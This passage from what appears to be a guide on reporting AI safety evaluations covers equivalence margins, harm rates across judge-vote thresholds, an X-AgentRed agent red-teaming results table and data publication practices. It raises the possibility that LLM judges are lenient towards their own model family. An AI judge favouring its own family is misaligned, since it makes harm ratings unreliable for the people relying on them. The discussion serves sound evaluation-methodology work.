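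Failing to find a reversal doesn't show that the threshold is harmless. To show that, an evaluator has to decide in advance the largest difference that wouldn't matter, then show that the whole interval lies within that margin. Vasileva set a margin of 0.10 for the gap between models and people. GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon were both 0.06 behind, but only Astra could count as equivalent to the average rater, because its 90% interval (0.018 to 0.099) was inside the margin and Argon's (0.017 to 0.113) was not.

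### A version for harm rates

When target models write their own replies, the report should use a row for each vote threshold instead of each agreement band, so that every reply stays in the test. Each row should give the number of votes required to count a reply as harmful, followed by each model's harm rate and the difference between the two rates, with intervals for the rates and the difference. If both models answered the same prompts, the evaluator should pair their replies by prompt. A final row can give the average share of raters who objected, which needs no threshold.

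The same rule for reversals applies. Models X and Y, whose ranking depended on whether two or three votes were needed, would narrowly fail it. The 95% intervals for their differences of 12 and 8 points both exclude zero, but the 99% intervals, used to allow for five thresholds, both include it. With 200 replies per model instead of 100 and the same rates, both differences would pass, and the evaluator could move on to a second panel.

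*X-AgentRed* (2026), which searches for ways to make AI agents cause harm, includes a small table of this kind. Two judges, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, assessed the same scenarios.

| Target model | Either judge | Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 | Both judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 60.8% | 52.8% | 39.6% | 31.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 50.0% | 46.0% | 23.6% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 33.2% | 28.8% | 22.4% | 18.0% |
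| Claude Opus 4.8 | 28.4% | 16.4% | 19.6% | 7.6% |

The models rank in the same order in every column, but the gaps between them vary. GPT-5.6 Sol's harmful rate is 16.8 points higher than DeepSeek's when one judge is enough to count a response as harmful, but only 1.6 points higher when both must agree. The rates are consistent with a test of 250 scenarios per model, which would make the smaller gap four scenarios. A reader who saw only the last column would have no good reason to rank one model above the other.

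Separate columns for each judge are also useful. Opus 5 finds more harm than GPT-5.6 in every model except Claude Opus 4.8, which has the same developer as Opus 5. The judges differ most on GPT-5.6 Sol, where GPT-5.6 finds about half as much harm as Opus 5. Each judge may be lenient towards its own family, though four target models are too few to be sure.

*KSAFE-MM* (2026), a Korean safety benchmark, checked for this problem by rescoring three models with only the judge from a different family, and none moved more than two places. It also compared 12 target models under four ways of combining its judges, and the most and least vulnerable models were the same each time. This suggests that the ends of the ranking, where the gaps tend to be widest, are stable, but models in the middle could still change places.

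When LLM judges replace human annotators, the evaluator should also record what each judge could see. *Social Pressure Breaks Majority Voting in LLM Safety Panels* recommends reporting how reviewers perform both alone and with the shared information the panel receives. Agreement is weaker evidence when the judges have read the same message than when they worked separately.

### What to publish

The individual ratings are the most important data to publish, and readers can't recover them from majority labels. With one row per rating, containing the item, an anonymous rater code and the label, readers can calculate any threshold, band, soft label or human baseline, including ones the evaluator didn't consider. Gröger and colleagues released every vote in *CleanPatrick*, which allowed Lionetti and colleagues to rescore its programs against soft labels.

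Vote counts for each item are the next best option. They let readers change the threshold, but don't show whether the same person dissented every time. Similarly, the code-summary ratings that He and colleagues reanalysed list three scores for each summary without identifying the raters, so the researchers couldn't track one rater across items.

Some questions also require information about the raters' backgrounds. HateXplain doesn't record who its raters were, so Muhumuza and colleagues couldn't use it to test a method that gives chosen groups more weight. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of perspectivist research, notes that only a few datasets include such information, although researchers have released more since a 2024 count. Publishing this information can conflict with raters' privacy, especially when a panel is small enough for a reader to guess who someone is. Reporting only broad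 categories reduces that risk, and an evaluator can give vetted researchers access to the details.

The evaluator should publish the ratings, the models' replies, the instructions to raters, the rule for ties and the code that computes the scores. Before the test, the evaluator should record the main threshold and the reason for it in a dated document. If the replies are too dangerous to release, readers can still work out the harm rate at every threshold from a table showing how many of each model's replies received zero, one, two and so on harm votes.
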